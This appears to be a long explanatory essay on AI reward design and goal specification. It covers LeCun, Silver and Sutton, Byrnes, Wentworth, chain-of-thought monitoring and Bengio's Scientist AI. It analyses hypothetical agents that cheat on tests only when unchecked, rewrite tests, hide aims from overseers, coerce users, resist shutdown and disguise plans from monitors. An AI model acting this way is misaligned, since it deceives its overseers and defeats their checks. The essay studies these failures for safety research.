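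Baines and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind with their ship clerks, using a model with 26 billion parameters. When they fine-tuned it on ambiguous examples, the model that had read about the charter followed it 34% more than a comparison model did. When they used reinforcement learning on ambiguous tasks instead, without letting the model reason before answering, the difference was only 8%, and both models mostly chose the cheapest crew. When the model did reason first, reading about the charter gave a moderate advantage that shrank only slightly over 256 steps of reinforcement learning. In its reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheapest crew anyway, and the researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. Reasoning first is closer to how developers now train their most capable models,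 but 256 steps are too few to test Byrnes's prediction.

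## Building an evaluator for an artificial planner

If Byrnes is right that long reinforcement learning wears away values learned from text, future planners' goals will depend mostly on the evaluators people build for them. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he complains that hardly anyone studies how to build one. He says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and the rest on how to maximise it.

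Yann LeCun proposes a fixed cost function that the planner queries directly. V-JEPA 2 partly follows his architecture. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton propose a reward that adapts to feedback from users. Byrnes proposes a reward that depends partly on what the system is thinking. Developers of language models already use another kind of evaluator, a network trained on people's ratings.

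| Evaluator | What it reads | What it outputs | Whether it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's intrinsic cost | Present and predicted states | A cost | No, though another module can reweight its terms |
| LeCun's critic | The same states | A prediction of later intrinsic cost | Yes, it learns from experience |
| Silver and Sutton's reward network | The agent's dealings with the user and the environment | A reward | Yes, in response to user feedback |
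| Network trained on ratings | The model's answers | A reward | Only when developers retrain it |
| Byrnes's social reward | The situation and the agent's own thoughts | A reward | Partly: its basic circuits stay fixed, but its learned detectors update in some situations |

### LeCun's fixed costs and guardrails

LeCun set out his design in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Like PlaNet, the system searches for actions whose predicted results score well, but it minimises a cost instead of maximising a reward. The cost of a state *s* is

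$$C(s) = \underbrace{\sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s)}_{\text{intrinsic cost}} + \underbrace{\sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s)}_{\text{critic}}$$

Designers write the terms of the *intrinsic cost*, which act like pain and hunger, and learning never changes them. The *critic* learns to predict future intrinsic costs from memories of earlier states and the costs that followed them. Another module can adjust the weights *u* and *v* to emphasise different costs for different tasks.

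A robot that plans only ten seconds ahead shows why the design needs a critic. If its battery will last another hour, none of the futures it predicts include an empty battery, so the intrinsic cost gives it no reason to stay near the charger. A critic can provide that reason if it has learned that a long walk away from the charger usually leads to an empty battery.

LeCun calls such systems *objective-driven* and argues that designers can make them safe by building *guardrails* into the cost. In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton suggested that AI needs something like maternal instincts. LeCun replied that designers should hardwire systems so that they can act only to complete the objectives people give them, subject to guardrails. He named submission to humans and empathy as the main guardrails, added that there would be many simpler ones, such as not running people over, and compared them all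 to animal instincts. By 2026, AMI Labs, the company he founded after leaving Meta, was promising controllable and safe systems.

Suppose a robot is bringing someone tea. It can go through a crowded hall, which takes 2 minutes and has a 0.5 chance of a collision, or an empty corridor, which takes 5 minutes and has no chance of one. If the only penalty is 1 per minute, the robot chooses the hall. A guardrail that adds a penalty of 10 for a collision raises the hall's expected penalty to 7, above the corridor's 5, so the robot takes the corridor. This change requires no retraining or examples of politeness, which is an advantage over fine-tuning a language model, since a fine-tuned model may behave well on the examples and badly elsewhere.

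The guardrail works only if the world model predicts the collision and the cost function classifies it as one. If the designer's code detects people by their standing height, the cost function assigns no penalty to bumping into a crawling child. Collisions are also one of the easier things to define. In a 2022 paper, LeCun suggests that an agent could feel good when it perceives joy in the people around it, as a basis for empathy. But if the cost function responds to smiles, a capable agent would have a reason to drug people if that could make them smile.

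Byrnes calls LeCun's account of these costs "cursory and flawed". He thinks nobody knows how to write a reward or cost function that would make a powerful agent care about people. To implement "submission to humans", a designer would need code that picks out humans and their wishes among whatever concepts the world model has learned. In the discussion of his *Reward Function Design* (2025), he adds that someone who had a perfect version of the desired motive in code could put it straight into the planner, without reinforcement learning. LeCun's planner does use its intrinsic cost directly, so its safety depends on how good that code is, and also on the critic, which can learn the wrong thing even if every guardrail is correct.

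LeCun expects engineers to improve guardrails gradually, as they did with jet engines. Byrnes accepts that this works for now. If a simulated racing boat scores points by spinning in circles, its programmers can switch it off, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this method to fail once an agent can foresee that its programmers will switch it off if they dislike what it does, because the agent could then hide its aims. Jet engines can't anticipate inspections and plan around them, so their safety record is weak evidence about agents that can. Engineers may still get the guardrails right before agents reach that point, but LeCun hasn't shown that they will.

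### Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), a book chapter, Silver and Sutton predict that AI agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience. They don't want human raters to judge every action, because the world already contains many measurable signals, such as profit, exam results, energy use and heart rate. But an agent built to maximise one of these signals would pursue that signal rather than whatever its user wanted.

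Their answer is a neural network that combines the signals into a reward suited to the user's goal. In simplified form,

$$r_t = f_\phi(x_{1,t}, x_{2,t}, \ldots, x_{n,t})$$

where the *x*'s are the signals and φ stands for the network's adjustable settings. For the goal "improve my fitness", the network might compute a reward from heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. For "help me learn Spanish", it might use exam results. The agent learns to maximise *r*, while a slower process adjusts φ so that users report more satisfaction. If a user's knees begin to hurt, for instance, her complaints could lower the weight on steps. This lets a small amount of human feedback guide a large amount of learning.

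In a podcast, Silver discussed the example of a machine that covers the world in paperclips because someone asked it to make as many as possible. He suggested that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would notice people's distress and change its reward long before that happened. He also said he didn't claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remained.

Byrnes replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). If an agent is rewarded for the steps counted by a user's wearable tracker, it can get more reward by strapping the tracker to a paint shaker. If the tracker can't be fooled, the agent might get more reward by forcing the user to exercise and stopping her from switching the agent off. Adding her reported satisfaction to the reward gives the agent a reason to threaten her into giving good reports, and penalizing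 signs of distress gives it a reason to suppress them.

Byrnes thinks adjusting φ doesn't help. Suppose the network has 100 settings, one for each signal. If every combination of settings would make a powerful agent dangerous, even a clever method for choosing among them won't help. He compares the set of possible rewards to a 100-dimensional snake pit.

These examples assume a very capable agent and don't prove that every combination is dangerous. A fitness app that can only send messages can't force anyone to run, and user feedback would probably correct most of its mistakes. But Silver and Sutton have superhuman agents in mind. The two levels could also conflict. An agent that plans to maximise its present reward for steps could have a reason to keep the user from complaining, just as Everitt and colleagues' agent had a reason to walk around the user who would correct it.

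A designer could limit the damage by rewarding only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour. A plan to take control of the user's life would then rarely work soon enough to be rewarded. Some of Silver's colleagues at DeepMind have studied such a method, called MONA, which rewards immediate results and a person's judgement of whether each step seems sensible. The MONA researchers see danger in strategies that people can't understand, whereas Silver and Sutton count them among the benefits. Byrnes agrees with the MONA group about the danger but thinks the method would sacrifice too much of the planner's ability to carry out long plans.

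### Honest work and undetected cheating

Silver and Sutton's rewards depend on things an outside observer could measure. Byrnes calls such rewards *behaviourist*. He argues in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) that they will eventually produce agents that pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to do serious harm. A designer may intend to punish lying, but the reward function can punish only detected lies.

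Suppose a company trains an agent to repair software and gives it 10 points whenever the program passes its test. The agent can try to fix the bug, which works six times in ten, or it can rewrite the test so that any program passes. A reviewer checks one task in five and, if the agent rewrote the test, always notices and replaces the 10 points with a penalty of 30.

| What the agent does | Average on checked tasks | Average on unchecked tasks | Overall average |
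|---|---|---|---|
| Always tries to fix the bug | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Always rewrites the test | −30 | 10 | 2 |
| Rewrites the test only when it won't be checked | 6 | 10 | 9.2 |

The reviews make constant cheating worse than honesty, but an agent that can predict them does best by cheating only on tasks that won't be checked. More reviews would shrink this advantage without removing it. With 19 tasks in 20 checked, selective cheating would still average 6.2. An agent that couldn't predict the reviews would do better by being honest once the reviewer checked more than one task in ten.

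In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to document their safety measures before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines recommend penalising models that exploit flaws in their training tasks, tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, and setting thresholds at which training must stop. The penalties alone could teach a model the policy in the table's last row, but the tracking might reveal that policy.

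Developers can also set traps, in which an agent seems to have a chance to cheat unobserved but somebody is watching. Byrnes recommends traps as a check but doubts that they would remove the desire to cheat. He compares the agent to someone who likes good scones and buys a bad one. She still likes good scones but learns that this shop's aren't good. Similarly, an agent caught in a trap may learn only that this chance to cheat wasn't real.

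He also mentions a prisoner who has been caught trying to escape several times. If the guards all died in a riot and a bus were waiting outside, nobody would expect him to stay in his cell. This comparison is less convincing, because the prisoner wanted freedom long before anyone locked him up, whereas the designer hopes that punishment will shape what the agent wants while its desires are still forming. The scone example addresses that hope more directly, though it also assumes that the agent already values successful cheating.

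Byrnes argues that reinforcement learners already pick up exceptions to rules when these affect reward. For example, MuZero can learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghost has turned blue. An agent therefore can't be relied on to learn "follow the rules" just because it is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice". Simplicity could decide between two rules that earn the same reward, but in the software example the rule with the exception earns more.

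Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested that the reward function should become more intelligent along with the agent. Byrnes takes this to mean that AI assistants would help catch cheating. He grants that they could keep an agent from becoming much more deceptive, but he thinks they would miss some cases, and in those the agent would still earn reward for avoiding detection. The assistants might also be deceptive.

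Byrnes admits that his argument isn't conclusive, since reinforcement learning often fails to find the strategy with the highest reward. The software example supports the claim that such rewards can favour hidden cheating, but it gives much less support to his prediction that an agent would go on to copy itself onto the internet and seize power. An agent could learn to rewrite tests on unchecked tasks without having any wider goals. Byrnes once relied more heavily on the idea that there is a smooth continuum from small deceptions to large ones, but he stopped treating it as decisive after a reader criticised it.

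### Rewards that respond to thoughts

Parents can punish only the lies they discover, yet many children grow up to be honest even with people who would never catch them lying. Byrnes thinks this is because the human reward function responds to thoughts as well as to events. If an important person says something confusing and you realise an hour later that it was a compliment, you feel pleased, although nothing around you has changed.

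In one of his thought experiments, a supernatural being offers to buy his spouse a bubble tea if he presses a button that destroys a distant planet of happy aliens. He would never see the aliens, and nobody would know what he had done. He refuses, because thinking about their deaths is immediately unpleasant. An agent with a behaviourist reward would receive a reward for the tea and no penalty for destroying the planet.

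The aliens might have no faces and speak in gurgles, so no inherited circuit could recognise them. Byrnes explains his reaction with a simpler case. An innate circuit can detect a big spider in view but not one hidden behind the sofa. If only visible spiders produced a bad signal, closing your eyes would be a relief, and you would soon learn not to worry about hidden spiders. He suggests that a Thought Assessor trained on visible spiders also responds to the thought of a hidden one, and that this response affects the reward. The value function therefore keeps treating hidden spiders as bad.

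Compassion may work the same way. Byrnes proposes that innate responses to faces, voices and touch train a detector for other people, and that the detector learns only when people are present. It still responds to thoughts about absent people, but because it isn't learning at those times, it doesn't gradually learn that they don't matter. This is one way to block some updates to a planner's desires while allowing others.

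A comparable reward for the software agent might subtract 5 points whenever a detector found that the agent was planning to rewrite a test, whether or not the reviewer was looking. Cheating on an unchecked task would then earn 5 points instead of 10, less than the 6 the agent can expect from honest work.

Byrnes also wants to imitate what he calls *approval reward*, the pleasure of impressing people one admires. People get a weaker form of it, perhaps thousands of times a day, just from imagining how they would look to those they admire. He thinks this is why someone can feel proud of acting honestly while she does it, even if honesty gains her nothing. But the same drive can make her want to impress a friend tomorrow, and lying may be the easiest way to do that.

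Byrnes doesn't have a complete design. His account of how the brain produces compassion is a set of hypotheses, and testing it will take better maps of the brain's connections and other experiments. Designers would also need an artificial substitute for the innate responses that show the brain what a person is. Even with the right drives, they would have to find the right strength for each one. Byrnes says that people at either extreme of almost any innate drive have serious psychological problems, and that he wouldn't know how to choose a good level without trial and error.

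One reader suggested searching for good reward functions by simulating groups of agents that have to cooperate. Byrnes thinks trial and error could help set the strengths, but only after theorists have found a family of reward functions that includes some good ones. A simulation could also mislead its designers, since agents raised among other AIs might become compassionate towards AIs and indifferent to people.

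Copying human social instincts perfectly wouldn't guarantee kindness either. Someone who finds other people's suffering painful may help them, but she may also avoid thinking about them or decide that they don't count. History has many examples of both. Byrnes accepts that these instincts are less reliable than they seem in theory and that his approach may not work.

### Whether grading thoughts teaches concealment

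A reward that responds to thoughts seems to break a rule that many AI safety researchers take seriously. Eliezer Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that training a system against a detector of bad thoughts partly trains it to have better thoughts and partly to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called this "the most forbidden technique". He advised training on what a system produces, and using any method of reading its thoughts only to find out what it is doing.

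Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that if training doesn't directly reward or penalise this reasoning, it may reveal things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. Suppose a model asked to fix a bug writes "I'll just rewrite the test" and a grader penalises it for that sentence. The model could avoid the penalty by fixing the bug, or by rewriting the test without mentioning it. In the second case, the developers would lose their best evidence of the cheating.

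OpenAI's September guidelines take the same position. According to The Indian Express, they say that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning during reinforcement learning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. OpenAI had earlier discovered that some of its graders had accidentally seen this reasoning. It found no clear sign that this had made the affected models harder to monitor, though it couldn't rule out effects that are hard to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. This suggests that a model's reasoning can remain useful evidence after a limited amount of such grading, but it is weak evidence about what happens when developers apply strong, deliberate pressure.

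Reasoning can also become less informative for other reasons. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use didn't seem to make monitoring much worse. More recently, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes tests, run during training and before release, of how easy a model is to monitor. Keeping graders from seeing the reasoning removes one incentive to hide things but doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is complete.

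Byrnes addresses the apparent conflict in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). He thinks Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz are completely right about language models. His own proposal is for a system that keeps its beliefs and desires in separate parts and updates them in different ways. As a simplified picture, he suggests that the desires give each thought a weighted sum of its features:

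$$v = w_1 b_1 + w_2 b_2 + \cdots$$

The *b*'s describe the thought and belong to the world model, which changes only to make better predictions. The *w*'s are the desires, and reward changes them.

In the software example, let *b*<sub>1</sub> be the probability that the test passes, and let *b*<sub>2</sub> be 1 if the plan involves rewriting the test and 0 otherwise. The honest plan is (0.6, 0) and the cheating plan is (1, 1). An agent that has learned the weights (10, 0) from unchecked tasks gives the honest plan a score of 6 and the cheating plan a score of 10. After the detector has repeatedly taken off 5 points for cheating, the weights become (10, −5), and the cheating plan scores 5, below the honest plan's 6. The agent still describes the cheating plan as (1, 1), so the detector can read that description as well as before.

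In a language model, the same weights produce the thoughts and the behaviour, so training could change the description. The model would still rewrite the test but would represent the plan as (1, 0). The detector would not flag the plan, which would earn 10 again.

A week after publishing this defence, Byrnes added a correction. The world model may already contain a way to disguise cheating from the detector, or the agent may come across one by chance. Reward would then strengthen that disguise, and partly successful disguises could lead step by step to better ones. For example, the software agent might think of rewriting the test as "making the test more flexible", much as people call fraud creative accounting. Byrnes still considers his design much more promising than training a language model on its thoughts, because reward can't directly create a disguise that the world model doesn't contain.

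Byrnes supports the same restriction as OpenAI for today's language models, so the two positions conflict only over the planners he has in mind, and only in part. Separating beliefs from desires blocks the most direct route to concealment, but the correction shows that reward can still favour disguised plans. Anyone who used such a reward would need some other way to check the agent's intentions, because if the detector stopped flagging thoughts, the agent might have become honest or might have found a thought the detector misses.

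The defence also requires a system's desires to be separable from its other parts, which may not be true of present systems. One reader proposed using *gradient routing*, which restricts which parts of a network a training signal can change, so that penalties for bad thoughts would alter only the parameters responsible for desires. The reader acknowledged that nobody knows whether a network has such parameters, or whether designers could create them without making the system less capable. Millidge argues that training tends to merge the parts of a system, which would be a serious obstacle to keeping them separate.

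People disagree even about whether to study these methods. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends the research but describes opponents' fear that companies will adopt the methods to make models more capable and in doing so break the tools auditors rely on. Researchers could reduce that risk by working on small models and testing each one with a second detector that played no part in its training. If the second detector kept finding bad plans after the first had stopped, the training would have taught the model to hide them from the first.

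## Setting the goal in the planner's own concepts

A reward function shapes a planner's goals indirectly, and the designer hopes that learning attaches value to the concept she had in mind. Some researchers would rather let the planner learn about the world first, by whatever method works best, then find the right concept in the planner and make that the goal. CoinRun's agents learned to go right because the coin had always been on the right in training. If the network had a concept of "coin", a designer who could find it and make it the target wouldn't have needed training levels with the coin elsewhere.

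### The pointers problem

John Wentworth calls the main obstacle the *pointers problem*. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), he treats a person as an agent whose utility depends on *latent variables*, things she infers but never observes directly, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. She may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, even though she will never find out, and merely believing it wouldn't satisfy her. But "friend" and "happy" are parts of her model of the world. Someone else might want ghosts to be happy in the same way, and it is unclear what a helpful AI should do for him if there are no ghosts.

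An AI that used a person's own world model would share that model's mistakes and predict badly. If it used a better model, the things the person cares about might not appear in it.

Asking people what they want doesn't remove the difficulty. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. Most people wouldn't notice a genocide that the pictures didn't show, so the AI might conclude that they prefer genocides that aren't reported in the news. It could ask them to rank its actions instead, but then they would have to predict what each action would do. A medieval farmer couldn't sensibly rank a plan that involved genetic engineering.

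Wentworth thinks many concepts correspond to something outside the mind. Trees all over the Earth share a pattern, and studying one helps to predict others, so even an alien would have a reason to learn the concept. The idea that different learners converge on the same concepts is called the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. It is easier to believe about trees than about fairness, since people disagree about what is fair even when they agree on all the facts.

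A planner may also have concepts that people lack. *Alignment and Interpretability*, a talk published by FAR.AI, cautions against pretending that the machine's side and the human side are the same. It suggests that people might learn from the rationale for move 37, which surprised expert players when DeepMind's AlphaGo played it in 2016.

### Carrying a goal into a new model

Even if a planner's concept matches the designer's today, the planner may later replace its model of the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) considers an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature. Its designer defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, and the agent can then no longer use the old goal to choose what to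 do.

De Blanc's remedy is to translate each state *s* of the new model into states *s*′ of the old one and carry the utilities across:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(s')$$

Here φ gives the probability that each old state is the right match for *s*. A program searches for the best φ and for a second map in the opposite direction. With good maps, either model can stand in for the other. If the program translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, and translates that result back, it should end up close to what the new model predicts. The two models should also agree about what the agent will see.

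He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The table shows the best mapping the program found in ten runs. The last column applies the same mapping to a different goal, standing in the third of the four places.

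| Place in new corridor | Matching place in old corridor | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent whose goal was the right end still goes there, as most people would expect. The agent whose goal was the third place now goes to the fourth, because in both corridors that place is one step from the right end. This is correct if the designer chose the place for being near the right end, but wrong if she chose it for being two steps from the left end. She had no reason to say which she meant when using the old model. De Blanc's method compares only the structure of the two models, so it can't recover her reason.

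De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He also considers defining the goal in terms of what the agent senses, since its possible sensations stay the same when its model changes. He rejects this because a designer usually cares about the world outside the agent.

### Replacing the target of a search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth proposed setting an AI's goal using a concept it has already learned. Researchers would find the AI's internal concept for whatever they want it to pursue, such as what its user intends, and the process inside the network that searches for plans. They would then rewire that process so that the chosen concept becomes its goal. This would be like entering a new destination in a car's navigation system, which leaves the map and the route-finding method unchanged.

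For this to work, the network must contain a search process that can take different targets, and its concepts must be close enough to human ones to express the right target. Wentworth expects that researchers would have to write the target in the network's own concepts rather than find it already there. They might also have to repeat the edit during training, so that a half-formed search doesn't become dangerous before they retarget it. He guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values".

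One reader doubted that trained networks would contain such a search. A network that can do only 10<sup>15</sup> operations can't compare 10<sup>100</sup> plans. It might compare ten, or a million, so most of the important work is deciding which plans to consider. The habits and shortcuts that generate those plans could be specific to the old goal. Another reader gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program whose tables of solved endgames would be useless if its goal were changed from winning to having as many pawns as possible.

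Wentworth answered that some shortcuts work for many goals. For example, someone in a maze can ignore the walls and use straight-line distance as a rough guide, whatever the destination. He also argued that people have a search process that accepts new targets, because a colleague of his had found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipped books abroad by Christmas and moderated online debates. These tasks show that people can plan for many purposes, but they were presumably all means to something else the colleague wanted. Wentworth would replace the outermost target, the one for which the search creates its sub-tasks, and giving someone a new assignment doesn't change that target.

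Recent experiments give the proposal mixed support. Researchers changed a Sokoban network's plans but didn't find a separate goal to replace. They could move the maze-solving network's destination, though that network may not have planned at all. V-JEPA 2 is easy to retarget because its programmers built the search and included a place to specify the goal. Retargeting therefore looks most feasible in systems designed to allow it, but Wentworth hoped to use it on systems without such a design.

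Strong search also exploits small errors in the target. Suppose a network's concept of a good outcome scores nearly every plan correctly, from 0 to 10, but mistakenly gives one harmful plan in a million a score of 100. A planner that compares ten random plans before each decision will find such a plan about once in 100,000 decisions. A planner that compares ten million will almost certainly find one every time and choose it. So the same concept may work well in a weak planner but fail in a stronger one. Similarly, Wentworth wouldn't trust the method with a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

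### Attaching value to a concept

In 2023, Byrnes proposed a related plan for brain-like planners, which would have a separate value function, so nobody would have to find a hidden search process. His example is a woman who hears the person she most admires say that the moon is wonderful. If this impresses her enough, the concept "moon" acquires a high valence. She may start collecting moon-themed cards or volunteer as an astronaut, and she would be horrified to learn that a villain planned to blow up the moon. Nobody has to reward her separately for any of this, because each of these thoughts includes the concept "moon".

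An engineer could do something similar to a planner by editing it directly:

1. Train it until it understands human language well enough to have a concept of human flourishing.
2. Find the activity that stands for the concept, perhaps by recording which units become active when people in videos use the words.
3. Check that this activity represents flourishing itself by studying when it occurs and what it connects to.
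4. Edit the value function so that the activity has a very high value, and reduce the value of everything else.

In the simplified weighted sum that Byrnes uses for desires, making flourishing the goal might mean giving it a weight of 10 and everything else 0. The thought of recharging a battery would then score 0, but the thought of recharging it to deliver medicine might involve flourishing to a degree of 0.3 and so score 3. A planner that always connected recharging to flourishing would still recharge. Byrnes doubts that a real planner could trace every chore back to its purpose, so he would let it learn new values for useful steps.

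This gives later learning a way to undo the edit. Byrnes doesn't think such a planner would label its goals as means or ends, so keeping its battery charged might eventually compete with flourishing. He hopes a step toward a goal would always gain less value than the goal itself. Engineers could also keep the value of flourishing from fading and keep any other value from coming close to it, but they would have to do so for as long as the planner kept learning.

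The planner also has to learn the concept before it is able and willing to resist the edit. The engineer might pick out the wrong concept, such as "someone saying 'human flourishing' in a video". Byrnes thinks it would be harder still to find a concept such as "I am being sincerely helpful". Videos of helpful people wouldn't identify it, because it concerns the planner's own motives, and a planner that was only pretending to help might act the same way.

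Researchers can find some abstract concepts inside language models and use them to change the models' behaviour. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity while it gave answers that displayed a trait, such as flattery, and while it gave answers that didn't. They called the difference between the two averages a persona vector. Adding the flattery vector to the model's activity made it flatter people more, and subtracting it made it flatter them less, though large changes in either direction could reduce the model's general ability.

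These experiments only partly test Byrnes's plan, because making a concept more active isn't the same as making it more valuable. In 2024, Anthropic amplified the activity representing the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models. The model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations and sometimes claimed to be the bridge. This resembled a preoccupation with the bridge more than a goal of protecting it. A direct test would need a planner with a separate value function and a choice between plans that preserved the valued thing and plans that didn't.

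### When the concept changes

Byrnes has become more pessimistic about his plan since he proposed it. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he says the plan's main danger is that concepts are loose bundles of associations that change with learning. He gives the example of a planner that values being *corrigible*, or open to correction and helpful to the people in charge, and has a chance to persuade an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up his faith. Persuading him would fit some parts of the concept and conflict with others. New technology could create stranger cases, and the original edit would not determine how the planner should evaluate them.

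A person who faced such a case could think about it repeatedly and notice how each possibility made her feel. In Byrnes's view, her innate social drives would keep producing new reactions. A planner whose goal came from a single edit would have no such source of reactions. It might form a preference almost at random, or replace the confused concept with new ones that it didn't value at all.

One reader replied that Claude models can already reason about unfamiliar moral cases using intuitions from their training, and that people may be no better at this. The reader's example was an ancient Egyptian, who would probably disapprove of much of modern morality. Byrnes repeated his view that future systems will rely less on imitating people, but said he might have been thinking about part of the problem wrongly. The example weakens the contrast with people, but it is no reason to expect an edited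 planner to end up with values its designers would accept.

A planner might also defend a mistaken concept. Byrnes argues that someone who loves the moon wouldn't tape a paper circle to the ceiling and make herself believe it was the moon. She would judge that plan by her present values, and it does nothing for the real moon. Another reader pointed out that this holds only if she can already tell the paper from the moon. If all she knows of the moon is a white circle, she will protect the paper. She may refuse to learn the difference, because protecting a distant rock is harder and protecting the paper already succeeds by her present values. The reader compared this to people who value peace and harmony but only avoid conflict, leaving its causes in place.

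In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes calls the choice of reward function by far the most important place for designers to intervene. He doesn't know how to install a complicated goal described in ordinary language, such as what people would want if they knew more. He thinks installing concepts that are simple, concrete or easy to check against an immediate result might work, but these make poor ultimate goals for a ruthless planner. For example, an AI whose goal was to please people with its next answer would try to convince them whether or not the answer was right.

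### Stating the goal in words

In 2024, the AI alignment researcher Seth Herd grouped these proposals as ways of selecting goals from learned knowledge. He compared them to teaching an alien what kindness means. A teacher could show the alien many kind acts, but it might conclude that the lesson was about charity and that charity was bad. If she could read its mind, she could wait until it thought of kindness and say "that!" A shared language would help even more, because she could describe what she meant.

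Herd argues for this approach on the grounds that prediction teaches a system more than reward does. After each event, a learner can compare everything it expected to see with everything it saw, while a reward gives it only one number. He therefore expects concepts learned by prediction to be richer and to generalize better to new situations than anything a designer could build through rewards.

Herd's version for language models is the simplest. A developer builds an agent around a language model that plans for goals written in text, and she writes the goal she wants. The agent pursues that goal as the model interprets it. This works only if the model interprets the words roughly as the developer does and the written goal outweighs the model's other tendencies. He would start with a goal such as "do what I mean, and check with me", because it is easier to convey than human flourishing and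 lets people correct mistakes later.

There is some evidence that language is an effective way to reach a model's concepts. In 2025, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues at Stanford introduced AxBench, a test of methods for making a model's answers express a chosen concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than the existing methods that edited the model's internal activity. But the test measured short answers, and mentioning a concept in a paragraph is much easier than pursuing it through a long plan.

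In the ship-clerk experiment, a model sometimes quoted its charter and then broke it, which shows how a stated goal can fail. A developer who wrote "follow the charter" into such an agent's instructions could have pointed to the right concept without making that concept control the agent's behavior. Herd accepts that the practical meaning of a goal can change if any part of the network keeps learning, which is one reason he wants people to remain able to adjust the system.

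The line between selecting goals and rewarding them may be less clear than Herd first suggested. A reader pointed out that training on human ratings might also work by selecting among concepts the model already has. Herd agreed and said that "explicit goal selection" might have been a better name for his category. In all of these proposals, somebody deliberately picks the concept, whereas with ratings, the concept is whichever one best explains the raters' choices.

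### If the goal were exact

Byrnes argued that proposals for good motives are rarely precise enough to put straight into a planner, because they usually leave out which parts of a learned world model represent a human, a shutdown switch or a human's desires. He remarked that a perfectly coded motive could go straight into the planner, which raises the question of why anyone would then keep a reward function.

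*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that human values can't be specified exactly. It says they come from many separate mechanisms that evolved at different times and respond to different situations, so they can't be reduced to a single utility function. This is a reason to doubt that anyone will write down all human values, but someone might still be able to define a narrower goal exactly for a planner.

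A reward function doesn't need to contain the concept it teaches, as Byrnes's cake example shows. This is an advantage when the designer has no exact goal, because someone who can detect a few good examples but can't define what they have in common may still be able to use rewards.

A planner with an exactly specified goal wouldn't need a separate reward function as a source of goals, but reward could still help it learn what leads to them. AlphaZero can score any finished game by the rules, but it has to learn which unfinished positions are promising because its search can't follow most of them to the end. A planner with an exact goal for the next century would probably need similar estimates, and it could learn them by treating progress towards the goal as a reward.

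Byrnes also sketched a method that combines rewards with concepts. People would watch videos and mark each second that showed human flourishing. These labels would train a detector attached to the planner's world model, and the planner would receive reward whenever its thoughts activated the detector. A reader objected that the detector might not work for the unfamiliar plans of a more capable system, and Byrnes agreed. The method would also let the planner exploit errors, as Wentworth's edited search does.

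### A predictor without a goal

A designer could avoid choosing a terminal goal by building a world model without an evaluator. In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a system of this kind, called *Scientist AI*, and Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop it. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. The system would try to explain what people say and do, whereas a language model learns to imitate people and later to please them.

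The system would give probabilities rather than commit itself to one theory. In simplified form, the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x*, given data *D*, is

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\,P(y \mid x, T)$$

where each *T* is a possible theory. Suppose that an AI agent wants to run a chemical process. One theory, with a probability of 0.9, puts the chance of an explosion at 0.1%. Another, with a probability of 0.1, puts it at 20%. The overall chance is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 2.1%. Bengio's group suggests using such estimates as a guardrail that blocks an agent's action when the probability of harm is too high. With a limit of 1%, the guardrail would stop the process, although the most probable theory considers it safe.

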